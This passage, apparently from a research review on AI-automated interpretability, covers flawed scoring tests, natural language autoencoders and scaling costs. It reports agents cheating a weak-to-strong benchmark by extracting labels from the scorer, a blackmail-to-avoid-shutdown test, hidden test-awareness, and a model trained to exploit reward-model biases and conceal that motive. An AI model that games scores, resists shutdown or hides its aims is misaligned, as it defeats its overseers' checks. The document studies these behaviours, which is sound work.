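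Chen found that a rule can score well on these tests without reading the explanation. In one common test, a language model sees a short extract with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The software that prepares the extracts usually puts the strongest activation in the exact centre. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked scored 97.9% on 500 features of GPT-2, while the language models that read the explanations scored 83.8%. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, but the rule still scored 88% under a less favourable assumption.

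OpenAI's original neuron data has a similar flaw. Its files list the passages with the most activity first, so predicting activity throughout the first five passages, and nowhere else, scores 0.227, higher than GPT-4's 0.16.

Chen found no sign that the language models exploited the central position, so the existing scores are not necessarily wrong. But they are not enough to establish that an explanation is good, because a method that ignores the explanation scores higher. This flaw can be fixed. When Chen cut natural text at random points, one grading model scored 0.331 with the correct explanations and 0.013 with explanations for other features.

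Scores also depend on arbitrary choices in the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) experimented on two models, varying the source of the text, the random sample of examples, the model that wrote the explanation, and the phrasing. Together these choices affected the scores more than the design of the sparse autoencoder did. For three of the four scoring methods, the ten best features in one random sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. An agent that used one of those three methods to decide which features to study further would be choosing almost at random.

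Haklay and colleagues propose a way to check groupings of attention heads on the network itself, without relying on human or AI opinion. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the network's output. The researchers measured this change for every pair of heads and gave a grouping a high score if heads within a group were interchangeable and heads from different groups were not. On the five circuits they tested, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the human experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's average score was below the experts' on all five.

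The agent's best attempts did better. On three of the five circuits, the highest-scoring of fifteen runs beat the human grouping. Copies therefore help because an AI can make many attempts and keep the best, as long as the score is trustworthy. Selecting on this score would also create pressure to game it. The score measures only which heads belong together, so a perfect grouping could still come with a wrong description of what the heads do.

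### Automated researchers on problems with a clear score

AI agents have done much better in a neighbouring field where success is easy to measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety. In this problem, a weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from them. The task is to get the stronger model to perform as if it had learned from correct labels. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise an AI more capable than they are.

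The score is the share of the gap that a method closes:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Suppose, for illustration, that the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. A score of 0.23 would then mean that the student reached 64.6%, and a score of 0.97 that it reached 79.4%.

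The agents worked far more hours than the two people and could submit unlimited attempts for scoring, so the result does not show that an agent is a better researcher per hour. But extra hours at $22 each are the advantage that copies provide. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, fields for which the agents had not developed it. The second-best method lowered performance on coding. A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system produced no significant improvement.

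The agents also tried to cheat in ways the researchers had not predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct and told the student to choose it, without using the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They also extracted some of the correct labels from the scoring service by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers found and disqualified such entries.

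One legitimate method, which scored 0.93, used white-box access. It trained a probe on the student's activations to find a direction that seemed to separate true from false, then gave more weight to the teacher's labels where the probe agreed. The method worked without an explanation of how the student computes anything.

In a later study, Anthropic had Claude reduce ten types of bad behaviour in other models, each measured by public benchmarks. For deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while those of six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The best methods differed much less, with Claude's performing 20% better than the best human proposal. The study's 28 human participants had at most eight hours and could not revise their methods after seeing results, so Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison. A monitoring model found attempts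 to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

Claude Sonnet 5 also worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In 60 hours it tried over 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. A weaker AI could thus improve a stronger model's measured behaviour without having to explain that model's network. The benchmarks would not reveal problems they do not test for.

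OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives figures on everyday research. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so greater ability may not explain the whole rise.

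These figures aren't about interpretability itself, but they make it likely that agents can handle the programming and routine experiments it requires. They also make it likely that the tests of interpretability agents understate what newer models could do, since those tests used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. They are much weaker evidence that agents would find true explanations, because the nine copies of Claude always had a number to improve. Anthropic chose the problem for that reason and says that most alignment problems are much less neat.

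### The tenth that does not speed up

The effect of speed on a whole project depends on the steps that stay slow. Computer scientists describe this with Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of the work cannot go faster and the rest goes *k* times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Suppose a tenth of the work in a 100-day project cannot be sped up. An AI that works a thousand times faster would finish the other 90 days' work in just over two hours, but the whole project would still take a little more than 10 days, an overall speedup of 9.9 times. Even infinite speed would raise that only to 10 times. If only 1% of the work could not be sped up, the same AI would finish the project about 91 times faster. To interpret networks twenty times as fast as people overall, an AI would need that fraction to be below 5%.

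Computing time is one likely source of delay. The networks in the weak-to-strong experiment were small, and each training run took less than two hours. If a run took the full two hours and an agent needed the result before planning the next one, it would complete 60 runs in five days, however fast it could think. Large models take longer to train, and some interpretability tools need training too. Attribution graphs, for instance, need a new replacement network for each new target.

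OpenAI's researchers seem to feel this shortage of computing power. In a survey, the median researcher said they would hypothetically give up either 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents. This suggests that they value a given share of computing power more than the same share of staff.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, which is too pessimistic in two respects. A better interpreter might need fewer experiments because it starts with better hypotheses, and the slow steps of many projects can run at the same time. If explaining a feature takes 10 days of unavoidable waiting, a thousand agents with enough hardware can still explain a thousand features in those 10 days. The limit applies most strictly when each discovery depends on the one before, such as when a new concept has to be worked out before it can be used to look for the next.

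One weakness of using many copies is that they tend to think alike. When Wen and colleagues gave the nine agents no starting directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and scored almost three times as high as the human researchers. They scored more than four times as high when each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Copies of one model might also share blind spots about a network, and they would not find these by checking one another.

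Judging the results may become the slowest step. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. So far, they have spent much less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. They expect this to change if agents optimise only for the score, because the methods could become too strange for people to check.

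The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on automating alignment research, sorts research into three kinds by how people judge it. In some fields, they check whether a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes new predictions that come true. In conceptual research, they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, and they have a much worse record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds, and suggests using AI researchers in those areas to develop better ways of evaluating the third.

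A causal explanation of a network can be tested by experiment, as in normal science. It predicts what will happen when someone changes a feature or an attention head, and an agent can make the change and observe the result. Much of the checking can therefore speed up too, provided that the agent commits to its prediction beforehand and someone else picks some of the tests. But it takes judgement to decide whether an explanation is complete enough to trust, and which of a network's many behaviours need explaining.

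Nanda, of Google DeepMind, doubts that human research will ever make interpretability reliable enough to guarantee the safety of a superintelligent AI. But he makes an exception for a world with AIs in a data centre doing the equivalent of thousands of years of work by brilliant interpretability researchers. He thinks this could well happen before superintelligence, but admits that he cannot reason well about the results. Such a workforce could produce unexpected breakthroughs, or inspect every feature in detail.

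His uncertainty is compatible with the view that evaluation will be the bottleneck. Thousands of years of work would help most where a test can show that a proposed explanation is wrong, because the agents could then discard nearly everything they tried. It would help less with ruling out a hidden aim, which may also be hard for reasons unrelated to the amount of labour. If the agents search a network and report no hidden aim, the people employing them still need another way to learn how good the search was. A separate team could plant hidden aims in copies of the network and count how many the agents find. This can go as fast as the search, but people would still have to decide whether the planted aims are representative of those that training might produce by accident.

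## Models trained to read activations directly

The interpretability agents described so far work much as people do, by running experiments and reading the results as text. A language model can also take in an activation directly, which people cannot do. Before processing a prompt, the model converts each token into a long list of numbers, and an activation is a list of the same kind. Software can therefore insert an activation where a token's numbers would normally go, and the model processes it like any other part of the prompt.

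A model needs training to make good use of such input. One approach is to train an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about an activation. This requires activations whose content researchers already know. In a method that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers instruct the target model to show a brief sense of "triumphant hubris" in its next reply, and they record an activation at the end of the instruction. The oracle receives only this activation and a question about how the assistant will write, and learns to answer that the reply will sound self-assured and victorious. With enough varied examples, it should learn to answer new questions about new activations.

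The wording of a question can mislead an oracle. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked why a model had given an answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. A question can also suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can answer yes without finding anything in the activation.

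### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a method that needs no questions. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both made from copies of the target. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation from one particular layer and writes four or five short passages describing it. The second, the reconstructor, is a copy cut off after that layer. It sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original activation. If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and *r*(*z*) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

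‖*h* − *r*(*z*)‖²

This is the first term of the sparse autoencoder's formula, with English text in place of the list of features. The reconstructor learns by direct correction, because the right answer is known. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation and learns by trial and error, becoming more likely to write the kind that led to a good reconstruction.

Researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

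1 − (average error of the reconstructions) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the mean is (0, 0). Guessing the mean gives a squared error of 9 + 16 = 25. If the reconstructor produces (2, 2) from the description, the error is 1 + 4 = 5, so the share of error removed for this activation is 1 − 5/25 = 0.8, compared with 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

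Plain copies of the target are a poor starting point because they were never trained to take a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so the verbalizer writes nonsense at first. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model reading them would be thinking about. They trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. After this stage, the share of variance explained was 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then raised it to 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

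The formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without Claude's guesses, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. A penalty for drifting from the initial writing style helps prevent this. The researchers checked whether the two models were using a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

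### What the method found in Claude

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before any plausible hint of it in the user's message. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

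Researchers can also use the descriptions to change the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model switched to rhyming with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. So at least some of what the verbalizer described was connected to what the model did next.

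A more important use is to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, but chose not to. In one transcript, its written reasoning expressed no suspicion, but the verbalizer produced the phrase "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers then examined 50 random tokens from each transcript in 16 sets of tests, and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the method found awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations.

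There is no ground truth for what a model suspects, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they strengthened the model's internal direction for being tested and fell when they suppressed it. It also tended to fall when they rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary requests. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a representation of artificial wording or benchmark formatting would pass the same checks. That is a fair objection to calling the state a belief, but even a signal of artificiality is useful to a company that wants to know whether its tests resemble real use. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it detected less suspicion than the model openly expressed, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long answer.

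### The audit of a misaligned model

The best test of the method used a model whose hidden goal was already known. Anthropic's researchers had earlier trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that grade AI answers during training. They then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes and avoided advising people to see a doctor. An auditor had to work out that all these odd habits served one goal, getting high scores from reward models.

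The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the target and, depending on the trial, use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. The researchers trained both autoencoders on general text that never mentioned the invented study. When the agent had no access to the target's training data, it found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without it. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea connecting the habits.

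Anthropic calls this a toy model and interprets the results cautiously. The auditor still failed about six times out of seven. If attempts were independent, ten of them would have a 72% to 80% chance of uncovering the motive at least once. But copies of one agent tend to repeat each other's mistakes, and someone would have to recognise the correct report among the ten. The choice of layer also mattered. The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the network. Versions that read a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models.

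### The cost of reading everything

The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. A 10,000-token transcript has 10,000 activations at any one layer, so describing them all takes about five million tokens. *Would this change your answer?* gives a price of $25 per million tokens for text from Claude Opus, so the descriptions would cost about $125. Assuming three quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours to read them. In practice, either another AI has to read the descriptions or people have to choose a few to read.

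Covering every layer of a 60-layer network would take 300 million tokens, and a separate autoencoder for each layer would add 60 training runs. One run for Gemma-3-27B, a medium-sized open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The verbalizer is also a full copy of the target, so each token of description takes more compute when the target is larger.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the amount of description by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing only the average. With groups of 16, the five million tokens would fall to about 310,000. Whether this works depends on how many tokens the relevant information spans. When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made up the result of a broken tool, averaging over more tokens led the descriptions to reveal this more often, until the window became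 longer than the made-up passage. When a version of the model was keeping a word secret, the word was detectable mostly in the activations at the start of its reply, and averaging diluted it. Averaging would make a hidden aim that appears only briefly just as easy to miss.

The same study also made each description cover more by giving one verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once, along with a summary of earlier positions. This revealed some secret words that descriptions of a single late layer had missed, without needing a separate verbalizer for each layer.

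### Useful descriptions full of false claims

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. One test text said that the singer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer correctly described a sentence about someone's actual full name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Such errors were typical, and for each autoencoder, more than 75% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Yet a separate model that saw only the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

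Some unsupported claims may still describe the activation correctly, since a model can represent things that are not in the text. But this is unlikely to explain three wrong names for one singer. Anthropic advises looking for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, because those are more often right than single details.

More training does not fix the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the descriptions contained more made-up claims and became worse written as the reconstructions improved. Lek and colleagues also cite a mid-2026 study by Zhang and Turner, which found that descriptions became less plausible during training. In Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%.

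Zhang and Turner also varied Claude's initial guesses. When they had Claude end every guess by demanding the destruction of Carthage, training soon removed the sentence because it didn't help reconstruction. They then had Claude write false statements related to the text, and training barely corrected them. Fewer than 1% of the final claims were plausible, but the autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% when it started from normal guesses. The descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly, which may explain much of the reconstruction accuracy. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training data, and Anthropic's own autoencoder for Opus 4.6 is more accurate. Still, the experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well from descriptions that are almost entirely false.

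Šekrst and Geld explain that this can happen because the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify an activation, and a false sentence can provide that as well as a true one. If "Kristopher Ellis" always appears for texts about a performer's real name, the reconstructor can learn what it stands for. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), true accounts won all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations, but only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent accounts of the same activation that contained one to four false claims. Guessing would give 50%.

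Mossing, who worked on Anthropic's original method, and Bazzani tried to reduce the verbalizer's false claims in the November study. Briefly, at the end of training, they had another language model reward claims that were true of the text and penalise false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but the verbalizer became worse at detecting concepts the researchers had inserted. When they kept the reward on longer, the descriptions became vague. The reward also applies only to claims that can be checked against the text, so it does not directly train the verbalizer to be truthful about a suspicion or a plan.

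Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction score instead. If an activation can point up, down, left or right, the description "horizontal" is true and rules out half of the possibilities. But the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the description doesn't improve the reconstructor's best single guess and the verbalizer gets no credit. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also gets a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to pick right. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth of invented claims.

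### What the descriptions leave out

Even an accurate description of an activation does not explain how the network computes. For the question about Dallas, a verbalizer's output might include "Texas" at the right moment, but it would not show which parts of the network turn "Texas" and "capital" into "Austin". When a rigged calculator returned 492, Opus 4.6 ignored it and gave the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, but the researchers needed an attribution graph to trace how that earlier result outweighed the calculator's.

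*Would this change your answer?* measured how much this omission matters for prediction. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a piece of code because two inputs were named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict the effect of such changes from the transcript alone, or with help from an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the claims where the change had a real effect.

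These tools did help in earlier tests on models with planted secrets, perhaps because a planted secret stands out as not belonging in the text. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, which is already visible in the transcript. The study also casts doubt on how much the descriptions contributed to Anthropic's own discoveries. Older Claude models were given only an outline of four odd behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated, and in at least 60% of attempts they named the right cause within three guesses, including the faulty training data behind the Russian answers. On this evidence, the readers are better at giving an investigator a lead or supporting a suspicion than at explaining what caused a behaviour.

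### Does a model explain itself best?

The privileged access hypothesis is that a language model can explain itself better than another model can explain it. In philosophy, privileged access is the special relation people have to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) introduces the term with the example of hunger, which people recognise in themselves without watching their own behaviour but others have to infer.

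Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, provide the main evidence in favour. They trained several models to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and tested them on features they had not seen. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100, a similar-sized model from another family, Qwen3-8B, scored 70, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 74. On whole activations, which none of them had trained on, the copy scored about 50, Qwen3-8B about 21 and Llama-3.1-70B about 34. The copy also learned faster, reaching between 71% and 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure, with 0.8% of the training examples.

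The advantage held for causal questions. Qwen3-8B learned to predict what it would output if researchers replaced some of its activations. It was exactly right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same task. When predicting the effect of removing a hint from a multiple-choice question, Qwen3-8B scored 83% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 58%. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored only 5% on the first task and 9% on the second, so a model evidently has very little ability to explain its own weights until it is trained to do so.

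The advantage does not strictly depend on a model explaining itself. Llama-3-8B, an earlier release with different weights, described the features of Llama-3.1-8B as well as the copy did. Li and colleagues found that explainers did better when their activations were more similar to the target's. The 70B model has longer activations and needs an extra layer to translate between the two formats. Training this layer in advance raised its score on whole activations from 13 to 34. Much of what looks like self-knowledge may therefore be a shared format, which a closely related model also has and a less similar model can partly learn.

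*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports the hypothesis without using activations. A model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did, even when those models were stronger. Some of this advantage may come from access to the model's written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason in writing before they answer.

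Other experiments found no evidence that models have privileged access to themselves. *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on examples of their own behaviour and of each other's, and each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. *In-Context Neurofeedback* recounts that, in an earlier report of models identifying their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is), the answers followed the style of the text the models had written rather than the actual setting, so any reader could have made the same guess. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a simple probe on the numbers that represent the input words, before the network has processed them, did as well as the models in several supposed tests of introspection.

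For behaviour, the advantage appears in some tests and disappears in others. The case for starting from a copy of the target or a closely related model is much stronger for reading activations. This matters for the same-target comparison because anyone with the weights can make a copy. Human researchers built all of these readers and receive the output in plain English, and *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes a website, Neuronpedia, where the public can use two of them. A superhuman interpreter might learn to use activations without turning them into English, and so keep the detail that a few short passages lose, but no experiment described here tests that. In the own-size comparison, copying guarantees a reader as capable as the target, however large the target becomes, but it doesn't guarantee that the reader is accurate.

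### Whether a copy shares the target's blind spots

A verbalizer made from a copy of a model's weights can sometimes report information that the original model cannot. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document itself. The information was inside the network, but the model did not use it when asked. The verbalizer could report it, so at least some blind spots are failures to report, and training can remove them.

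The audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 is encouraging for a similar reason. The researchers made the verbalizer from the misaligned model itself and trained it by rewarding informative descriptions. Its descriptions sometimes named the invented Oxford study, even though the model had learned to conceal its motive. Starting from the misaligned model probably helped, because its weights already contained knowledge of the study. One planted motive is too little evidence to show that a copy would always reveal what the original conceals.

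Other gaps probably do carry over. No reader can recover information from the target's activations if the target never represents it. The blogger's age may be an example, since neither longer training nor a better design improved the descriptions of it. A verbalizer can also fill gaps with its own general knowledge, as Lek and colleagues note, and one copied from the target starts with the target's knowledge and mistakes. Barez and colleagues add that some readers seem to reconstruct the input text and guess from that, which would make their answers sound right whatever the target was computing.

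The most worrying case is information that affects a model's behaviour but that the model cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the trigger for a hidden behaviour could be like this, and they don't know whether their method would find it. Asking a second copy of the model would not help if it couldn't describe the information either. A simpler tool might help. To build the probe that detected the hidden trigger, MacDiarmid and colleagues took a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and subtracted the activations for the answer "no" from those for "yes". They needed no example of the trigger or of the harmful behaviour, and no description from the model.

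## Whether the network under study outgrows its interpreter

A more capable AI is usually also a larger network, so an AI that studies a network its own size may lose the advantage its research ability gives it over people. When it studies itself, the network is larger than the ones people study now, and the successor it is about to train will probably be larger still.

### A simple growth model

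Let *N* be the number of weights in a network. Suppose that the research needed to understand the network to some fixed standard grows as *N*ᵃ, and that the research an interpreter of the same size can do in a day grows as *N*ᵇ. The time needed is the work divided by the daily output, so it grows as

*N*ᵃ / *N*ᵇ = *N*ᵃ⁻ᵇ

Self-study takes longer as the network grows if *a* is larger than *b*, and less time if *b* is larger. Suppose the work takes 100 days at today's size, *b* is 1.5, and the network becomes ten times larger. The time falls to 32 days if *a* is 1, stays at 100 if *a* is 1.5, and rises to 316 if *a* is 2.

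Both exponents are unknown, and the true relationships may not be powers of *N* at all. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) splits reverse engineering into three stages: dividing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. If a description fails, researchers have to revise it or divide the network differently. The time each stage takes can grow at a different rate, and the fastest-growing stage will eventually take up nearly all the time.

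The exponent *b* depends partly on hardware. A network with ten times as many weights needs roughly ten times as much computation for each token, so a data centre can run only a tenth as many copies. If each copy does five times as much useful research as a copy of the smaller network, the data centre's total output halves.

An AI can also become a better researcher without getting larger, through better training data, better training methods or more time to reason. The interpreter then improves while the network it studies stays the same size, though that network may contain more to explain if it has learned more.

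### The cost of inspecting every part

Suppose a network has *N* parts and each needs one inspection. The computing for each inspection may also grow in proportion to *N*, either because the interpreter is itself a network of that size, as the verbalizers in natural language autoencoders are, or because the inspection requires running the whole target network with one part changed. Inspecting every part then takes computing proportional to *N*², so a network with 10,000 parts takes 100 times as much computing to inspect as one with 1,000.

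The computing needed for training can grow just as fast. Under the rule that Google DeepMind used for its language model Chinchilla, the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of weights, so the computing for training also grows as *N*². Full inspection would then take the same multiple of the training computing at every size, but that multiple could still be too high. Chinchilla's training used about 20 tokens per weight, and processing a token in training takes about three times as much computing as processing one in ordinary use. If inspecting each weight took 1,000 tokens of ordinary use, full inspection would need about 17 times as much computing as training.

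If a small interpreter of fixed size is good enough, it uses the same amount of compute per part however large the network is, so interpreting a network ten times larger takes only ten times as much of the interpreter's compute. Claude Sonnet 5's work on the more capable Opus 4.8 is mildly encouraging, though it did not require Sonnet to explain the network. A small interpreter does not reduce the compute needed for experiments, because each one still runs the full target network.

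Testing interactions between parts takes more compute. A network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, and one with 10,000 parts has about 50 million. If every pair needs a test, and each test takes ten times as much compute on the larger network, the total compute rises about a thousandfold. Testing every possible group of parts is infeasible even for the smaller network. But most parts may interact with only a few others. If an interpreter can tell which 20 partners matter for each part, the number of pairs grows only in proportion to *N*, and the total compute returns to *N*².

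Finding those partners may be difficult in many current models, which contain alternative blocks of neurons called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Barez and colleagues point out that changing an activation can change which experts later layers use. The interpreter then has to separate the direct effect of changing the activation from the effect of switching experts.

### A shortcut for the experiments

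In activation patching, researchers insert a part's activation from one prompt into the network's run on another to see how the answer changes. Testing *N* parts this way takes *N* runs for every prompt (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*). Testing every neuron in a network with 64 layers of 25,000 neurons each would take 1.6 million runs for a single prompt.

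Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one backward pass, so the compute needed for a prompt grows as *N* instead of *N*². It assumes that doubling the change to an activation doubles the effect. This assumption is often wrong, and then the estimates can be far off.

Zhang and colleagues improve the estimates by testing a few parts exactly. Suppose exact tests on three parts show the estimates were too low by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The median error is 0.2, so the method adds 0.2 to the estimate for every untested part. This helps because the errors on a single prompt tend to go in the same direction. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights, the researchers made 256 exact measurements per layer. At that rate, the 64-layer example would need about 16,000 runs instead of 1.6 million. The total error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same amount of computing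 to check the largest estimates and left the rest uncorrected.

That still leaves most of the error, and the problem may be worse in larger models. The check in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) flagged 7.0% of estimates as needing correction in a model with 410 million weights, 14.9% in one with 1.5 billion and 19.0% in one with 2 billion. But the three models come from different families, so something other than size may explain the increase.

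### Evidence from larger networks

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of circuit analysis on a large model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights. They studied how it finds the letter beside the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but not how it determines which answer is right. Chinchilla's output is close to a sum of contributions from about 5,200 attention heads and blocks of neurons, so the researchers could calculate every part's direct effect at once. Forty-five of these parts accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect.

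Explaining those parts was harder. Some of the heads seemed to locate a position in a list, such as the third item, and copy the letter found there. This account worked for the labels A, B, C and D, but only partly when the researchers used random letters. The network's size may not be why the explanation was incomplete, since ARC had similar trouble with a network of 432 weights.

Sparse autoencoders come closer to providing an exponent. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. In a series of models built like GPT-4, the larger models needed more features to reach the same error, and adding features reduced their error more slowly. The amount of training text needed also grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. Each token takes more computing to process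 when there are more features, so training with ten times as many features would take about 45 times as much computing.

The autoencoder's reconstructions were also far from complete. When they replaced GPT-4's activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The curve that best fit the measurements included some error that would remain however many features the autoencoder had.

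In image recognition, single units are about as hard to understand in large networks as in small ones. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million weights. More than 1,900 online workers saw examples of images that activate a unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new images activates it more. With real photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, compared with 50% for guessing. They did much worse when the new images activated the unit less extremely. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

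If a unit is equally hard to describe in a small network and a large one, the work of describing every unit grows in proportion to the number of units, so *a* would equal 1 for this stage. But these networks are tiny by current standards, and the test covered only what activates a unit, not how the network uses it.

A network's design may matter more than its size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia, a family of language models in which each attention head has its own complete set of weights, with Qwen2.5, a family in which groups of heads share some of theirs. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time until a model had lost 80% of its performance on one of three tasks: choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, continuing a repeated sequence, or recalling facts that every model in the family knew. The table gives the number of heads removed.

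| Model | Choosing a name | Continuing a sequence | Recalling a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | no working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

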